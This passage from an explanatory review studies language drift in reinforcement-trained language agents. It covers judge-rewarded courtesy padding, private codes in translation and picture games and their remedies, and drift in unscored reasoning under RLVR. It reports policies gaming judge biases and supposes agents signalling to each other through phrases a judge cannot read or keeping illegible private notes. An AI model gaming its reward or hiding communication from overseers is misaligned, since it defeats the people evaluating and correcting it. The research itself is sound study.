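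Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, the average reply showed more than four of the 20 habits the penalties targeted. With penalties, it showed fewer than two, and the score on a mental-health benchmark was 3.84 instead of 3.39. The model that proposed the penalties also judged this benchmark, but a different judge found a similar difference. When the counselor talked with a simulated patient for up to four replies, the benchmark score still fell late in training without penalties, and some of the same habits returned.

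A short list could still be defended if a few large biases do most of the harm. No study has tested this directly, but the counseling results offer some support. Between its best point and the end of training, the unpenalized model lost 0.77 points on the benchmark's scale for natural, unformulaic communication, about half of its total decline. It lost 0.75 points on the other four scales combined. Several separate habits could have contributed to the loss on the first scale, however.

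Baldo and colleagues found that fixing a reward model's known biases was not enough to prevent new ones from doing harm. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data to counter the habits they had found. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on their test set (78.6% compared with 78.5%), but the policy then developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell.

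The size of a penalty matters as well as its target. Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, but a model that begins most replies that way has a problem. In the invented example, assuming the length penalty is also in place, a penalty of 0.05 for "I completely understand" would cancel the judge's bonus and keep the phrase at 20% of replies. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce it to about 3 replies in 100,000, so Mia would hardly ever say it, even when William needed to hear it.

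## How does judge-driven drift differ from drift into private codes?

The agents trained in SOTOPIA became wordier and more courteous, but anyone could still understand them. Several years earlier, researchers had studied agents whose language deteriorated until outsiders could not follow it. Those agents earned rewards only for completing a task together, and nobody scored their wording. The experiments used small networks in translation and picture games, so they are weak evidence of how fast a modern language model would drift. They are more useful for explaining why it might drift, because that explanation depends on the form of the reward, not the size of the network.

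### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected two translation networks in a chain. The first translated French picture captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already trained separately on human translations of talks. In joint training, the second network learned to produce the correct German caption from whatever English it received. The first network received more reward when its English led the second to assign the correct caption a higher probability.

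The reward did not depend on the quality of the English. The researchers measured that quality separately with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translation's.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
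| Both, with an added reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with added rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With the German reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table," but the German translation still correctly described an older man looking at the table. One trained model used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on this meaning together.

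Training the German translator alone gave 6 of the 8 points, so most of the improvement didn't require any change in the English.

The fluency reward was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the English message. It restored much of the English, but the writer began to overuse quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text and rare in captions. Fluent messages could still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for messages that another network could match to the captioned picture, which brought the English closer to the human captions.

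The messages also became extremely long because the writer had no incentive to stop, so the researchers had to cap them at the length of the French sentence. Growing length is not a reliable sign of judge-driven drift, since it can also occur when nobody judges the wording.

### Structure, meaning and interpretation

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divided language drift into three types. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one.

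*Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. The researchers measured this drift by the log-probability of a message under an ordinary language model. The average was −442 for this speaker and about −9 for a speaker that had only learned to write captions.

*Semantic drift* is a change in what words refer to. In one example, a speaker said "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. The measure is either the message's log-probability under a model that also sees the picture or its overlap with human captions.

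*Pragmatic drift* is the hardest kind of drift to notice, because the message can be fluent and true. One speaker said "Mike has a hat," which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. The measure of pragmatic drift is the difference between the trained listener's success rate and people's.

Agents that had never learned English understood each other in 98% of the harder games, while people who read their messages chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. A private code can also consist entirely of ordinary English sentences. Pragmatic drift occurred even when the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also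 adjusted both agents' vision networks, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

### Two cures for private codes

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the translation game with a different training algorithm and saw the same decay. German BLEU rose from 15.68 to 27.11, while English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5. Each round of their remedy, *seeded iterated learning*, starts with a copy of the current English writer. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the task together with the German translator for 4,000 steps and then translates a set of French sentences. The original writer, called the student, trains to imitate these translations for only 200 steps. The German translator then adapts to the student for 300 steps.

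The short imitation phase tends to pass on regular patterns and filter out irregular ones. The agents ended with a German score of 28.29 and an English score of 29.40, so good German did not require decayed English. The method suppresses drift only while it is running. When the researchers switched it off partway through training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising.

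Replaying human translations during joint training also protects the English, but Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that this protection suddenly failed after about 150,000 steps. Adding the replay to the teacher's training in seeded iterated learning avoided this failure.

Another way to reduce drift into private codes is to train the listener with several speakers who have different needs. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) tested this in a strategy game where an instructor network chooses commands in English and an executor network controls an army. Both networks first learned to imitate human players, then trained together to win. The executor sometimes learned to build a different unit from the one the command named. In *multitask training*, one executor served three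 instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths. Summed over all unit types, the executor's probabilities of building the wrong unit were 1.98 after multitask training and 2.98 after ordinary training.

Jacob and colleagues also paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. With their own instructors, the multitask executor had won 76.5% of games and the ordinary one 65.7%. With the new instructor, they won 60.7% and 48.4%, drops of about 16 and 17 points. Because the drops were similar, most of the multitask executor's lead seems to reflect better play in general. The direct count of wrong units is better evidence that it kept the meanings of words.

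### Swapping "hot" and "cold"

Suppose Mia touches a pan on the camp stove and says "hot" or "cold," and William then picks it up with or without a glove. They each get 1 point if he uses the glove for a hot pan or his bare hand for a cold one, and nothing otherwise. If Mia instead says "cold" for hot pans and "hot" for cold ones, and William reaches for the glove when he hears "cold," he makes the same choices and they earn the same points.

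In general, let o be what the speaker observes, m the message and a the listener's action. The expected reward is

J(S, L) = Σ p(o) · S(m | o) · L(a | m) · R(o, a)

where p(o) is the probability of the observation, S gives the speaker's probabilities, L gives the listener's, and the sum covers every combination of o, m and a. Let σ be any relabeling of the messages, such as exchanging "hot" and "cold," and let both agents adopt it:

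S′(σ(m) | o) = S(m | o)

L′(a | σ(m)) = L(a | m)

The new sum has the same terms as the old one in a different order, so J(S′, L′) = J(S, L). The message never appears in R, and the reward doesn't tie any word to its English meaning. Two words can be assigned meanings in two equally good ways, and ten words in 3,628,800. But if only one agent changes, William burns his hand, so private codes of this kind require both agents to adapt.

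When a judge reads the conversation, the reward r(o, m, a) includes the message. Suppose the judge gives 1 point for William's safe choice and another if Mia's warning was accurate. Each round earns 2 points in plain English but only 1 after the swap, because Mia now calls a hot pan cold. The judge learned English from human text and doesn't change when the agents do, so the symmetry is gone. If the judge looked only at whether William was burned, both ways of talking would earn the same reward, and the agents could still drift into a private code.

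The two kinds of reward also lead to different end points. For a fixed judge and a KL penalty, the earlier calculation gave a single best policy, which is the starting model's utterance probabilities reweighted by exp(reward/β). Separate training runs with the same judge should therefore tend toward similar habits, and we should be able to partly predict those habits from the judge's scores on the starting model's utterances. Under a task reward alone, many codes are equally good, so we can't predict from the reward or the task which word will end up with which meaning. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) describes this choice between equivalent messages as specific to the pair that trained together.

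The relabeling result is proven, but its application to SOTOPIA's judge is an inference. An easy way to test that inference would be to swap pairs of words in finished transcripts and have the judge score them again.

A KL penalty also favors English over a private code that gets the same reward. Suppose the starting model uses "hot" for a hot pan 99% of the time, and the trained model uses "cold" 99% of the time. For that pan, the KL term is 0.98 · ln 99, or about 4.5, which at β = 0.05 lowers the reward by about 0.23 points. Swapping the words doesn't raise the reward, so any penalty makes English the better choice. Polite padding does raise the judge's score, so the penalty only limits how far the model drifts toward it.

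A private code can also earn some reward by helping the listener, so a KL penalty doesn't always preserve English. In the picture game, the penalty raised people's success with one speaker's messages from 62% to only 69%.

### Why the freedom to drift is not a push

The symmetry means that a swap costs nothing, but it doesn't explain why agents would make one. Jacob and colleagues worked out when they would in a game with two messages. In terms of the pan, let s be the probability that Mia uses the words in their English sense, and l the probability that William understands them that way. They succeed if both use English or both use the swapped code, so

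J = s · l + (1 − s)(1 − l)

The slope of J with respect to s is 2(l − ½), and the slope with respect to l is 2(s − ½). Each agent moves toward the code the other currently favors. If u = s − ½ and v = l − ½, then following the slopes gives

d(u + v)/dt = 2(u + v)

d(u − v)/dt = −2(u − v)

The difference between the agents shrinks, while their sum, s + l, moves further from 1 in whichever direction it started. The agents keep English if the sum starts above 1 and switch to the swapped code if it starts below 1. If William starts at 0.7 and Mia at 0.2, the sum is 0.9, so William ends up with the swapped code even though he began closer to English. If Mia starts at 0.4 instead, the sum is 1.1 and both end up speaking English.

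In this model, two agents that already speak good English would never swap word meanings unless something else pushed them to, such as random exploration, a poorly trained speaker or an advantage in the game itself. In the strategy game, for instance, spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" did unexpectedly well. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is why the meaning of "swordman" shifted more than others.

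The same model explains why multitask training works. Two instructors share an executor that presses a red or a blue button. One needs red when it sees a triangle, the other when it sees a square. If both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel out at first. Meanwhile, each learns to use the executor's existing meanings, and both then reinforce them. An executor that starts out favoring English therefore keeps it, whatever the instructors' initial habits. The symmetry remains, since all three agents could still swap the words together without performing worse, but training no longer leads them to do so.

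### The two kinds of drift compared

| | Drift into a private code | Judge-driven drift |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Success at a shared task, with no score for wording | A judge that overvalues some feature of the talk |
| Who adapts | Speaker and listener together | The speaker, and its copy in self-play, but not the judge |
| Direction | Depends on the starting point, chance and the task | Toward what the judge overvalues |
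| Readability to outsiders | Often poor, although fluent sentences can carry private meanings | Usually good, but wordy or formulaic |
| What reveals it | An unfamiliar listener, or a fluency score if grammar decays | Human ratings at matched length, or a judge with different biases |
| What cures it | Fixed or varied partners, seeded iterated learning, multitask training | A judge closer to human taste, penalties for particular habits, training on human replies |

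Researchers have measured most of the effects in the middle column in small networks. For the last column, they have measured longer utterances and growing judge–human gaps in SOTOPIA. But the direction of the drift comes from the calculation, and most tests of the cures used single answers.

The picture game also allows a small quantitative comparison of the two kinds of drift. Lazaridou and colleagues trained four speakers twice, once with a listener that learned alongside them and once with a fixed listener trained on human captions. The fixed listener resembles a judge because its choice sets the reward and it never adapts. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last two speakers left their captioning model unchanged and learned only to choose among 20 captions it produced.

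| Speaker | Learning listener | People | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 | 81 | 75 |
| Captioner trained on captions and the game together | 94 | 71 | 80 | 68 |
| Caption chooser | 92 | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| Caption chooser that models the listener | 83 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

On average, the learning listener outperformed people by 10 points and the fixed listener outperformed them by 6.5, so fixing the listener reduced the gap without closing it. The speaker in the second row shows why. When it had trained with the learning listener, the fixed listener and people both understood 71% of its messages. After it trained with the fixed listener, that listener understood 80% and people 68%. The fixed listener had agreed with people, but it overstated the speaker's clarity by 12 points once the speaker had trained on its choices, and the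 same thing happens when a policy learns to please a judge.

The methods used against private codes probably wouldn't prevent polite padding, though this is an inference. Seeded iterated learning filters out patterns that are hard to learn from brief imitation, but "I completely understand" is very easy to learn. Multitask training gives the listener several speakers with different needs, but if one judge scores all the tasks, courtesy may earn points in each of them. A fixed partner stops two agents from inventing a code but doesn't change what the judge rewards. Training on human text is the main exception. It can help with both kinds of drift because it keeps words tied to their usual meanings and teaches the agent how often people use each phrase.

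### What each test can detect

A fluency score is the probability of an agent's text under a model of ordinary language. It easily detects text like "table table table," but it didn't reflect much of the change in meaning in the translation game. With the fluency reward alone, agents' English messages were slightly more probable under a language model than those from agents that also had the picture reward, but they were further from the human captions.

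Polite padding is even harder to catch with a fluency score, which is computed on one text at a time. Each courteous reply is something a person might write, but the agent writes such replies far too often. Stock phrases are also highly predictable, so adding them could improve the average score per word.

Measuring how probable human lines are under the agent should work better than measuring how probable the agent's lines are under a model of human language. Lu and colleagues used both measures and found that they can disagree. Seeded iterated learning produced English to which a language model assigned high probability, but the trained agent gave human translations a lower probability than an agent trained with replay did. Gandhi and colleagues' perplexity test, which showed a severe loss after judge training, also measured how probable human lines were under the agent.

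Pairing an agent with a new partner exposes a private code, because the partner never learned it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes that separately trained agents can be expected to cooperate only if they happen to use the same code. Randomly permuting messages during training made its agents better at communicating with strangers. But a new partner doesn't expose padding, because every English speaker understands a phrase like "I completely understand." Yu and colleagues' tests with several partners in SOTOPIA are therefore good evidence against a private code but weak evidence that the agents don't pad their replies.

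Human ratings at matched length, suggested earlier for Yu and colleagues' agents, address the padding more directly. Raters could still miss courtesies that replace useful content without adding words. A judge with different biases can help with those, as long as it doesn't share the first judge's taste. Shared taste is the weakness of judge panels. These are inferences from how the biases work, and no SOTOPIA study has made the length-matched comparison.

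Human raters also need to know what an utterance was for. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare English translations. When the raters could see the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the original model in 60% of comparisons. Without the French, they tended to prefer the original model, which wrote more grammatical English but translated less accurately. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reversal makes sense, because raters who can't see the source can judge only the wording. Someone who rates Mia's lines without knowing she wants the blanket can likewise judge only how nice they sound.

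### When the judge learns too

The symmetry argument depends on the judge staying fixed, as it did during policy training in the SOTOPIA studies. A developer might instead keep updating the judge on the agents' latest conversations to keep up with new tricks. If the judge learned only to predict whether the agents had succeeded, the agents and the judge could all relabel their words together without changing the reward or the judge's accuracy, so the agents would again be free to change what words mean. This is an inference, because no experiment described here has trained a language-model judge this way. The closest measured case is the learning listener in the picture game, whose choices determined the reward and whose success was often much higher than people's.

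The judge's training data would determine how much freedom returned. Fresh human ratings would tie the judge to ordinary English, because people wouldn't adopt the new meanings. A judge that started as a large language model would also strongly associate words with their usual meanings from the start, so a swap might never begin. But in the two-word model, strong initial associations only make a swap less likely, whereas a fixed judge penalizes it.

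Even with a fixed judge, two copies of an agent in self-play can choose freely among expressions that the judge scores equally. If "I hear you" and "I understand" earn the same reward, the copies could come to use one of them to signal that they will give in on the next turn, and the judge would still score it as ordinary courtesy. This would be pragmatic drift within judge-driven drift. Pairing the agent with an unfamiliar partner would reveal it, because the partner would miss the signal. This is a conjecture about SOTOPIA, but the "Mike has a hat" example shows that small networks can do something similar.

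### Text that nobody scores

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only the final answer. The model is then both speaker and listener, since it writes the reasoning and uses it to produce the answer. As long as the answer is right, the words in the reasoning can change meaning without lowering the reward.

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller studied this case in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer. They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output, and they prove that RLVR puts no upper limit on it. Supervised training on fixed examples does limit drift, because text that strays too far from the examples increases the training error. They emphasize that reinforcement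 learning makes drift possible without causing it, and they hypothesize that drift arises when a task forces the model to discover new behavior.

To test this, they trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, five times with each method. Three other language models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the final answer. Solutions by Llama and Gemma were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The areas between the two curves were −0.24 and −0.17, where a negative number means that reinforcement learning made the text less legible. For Qwen, the difference was only 0.02. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so this result fits the hypothesis. But with three models and one task, other differences between the models could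 also explain it.

The drift was mild. In one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that the dog cost $100, subtracted the discount and correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. The sentences are readable, but "the cost of the dog" now means the cost of grooming it.

Sullivan and Koller also had separately trained runs of the same model read one another's solutions. Runs of Llama and Gemma trained with reinforcement learning understood each other less well than runs trained on human solutions did. This would be expected if nothing keeps unscored text in a common language and each run drifts in a different direction. Judge-trained runs should resemble each other more, but nobody has tested this on conversing agents.

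Under another of their theorems, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and it becomes infinite if a model never gives a wrong answer that people sometimes give. A perfect model could therefore count as having drifted infinitely far while reasoning in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the result, but they argue that it still counts as drift because the same reasoning now leads to a different answer and so means something different. Their experiments did not test this theorem.

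An agent in a social scene could show both kinds of drift at once. If it reasons in private notes before it speaks and the judge reads only the spoken lines, its speech could become more courteous while its notes became harder to follow. A fluency test of the spoken lines would not reveal the change in the notes.

### Garbled turns

Some unreadable output is neither a private code nor a style that pleases a judge. Jiang and colleagues found repeated instructions and mixed languages in self-play even though GPT-5 was scoring the conversations. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) traced a similar problem in multi-agent games to a technical fault. In the worst runs, the probabilities the model gave its outputs during generation no longer matched the ones used in training. This mismatch distorted the updates, and the agents often stopped following the required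 format.

The scores can help tell these cases apart. With a private code, the training partner still responds correctly while outsiders fail. With judge-driven drift, the judge's score stays high while people's ratings lag behind. When training has simply broken down, the output usually does badly with everyone, including the training partner and the judge. Readability alone is not enough to distinguish them, because a judge can also approve gibberish, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *Echo-N1*.
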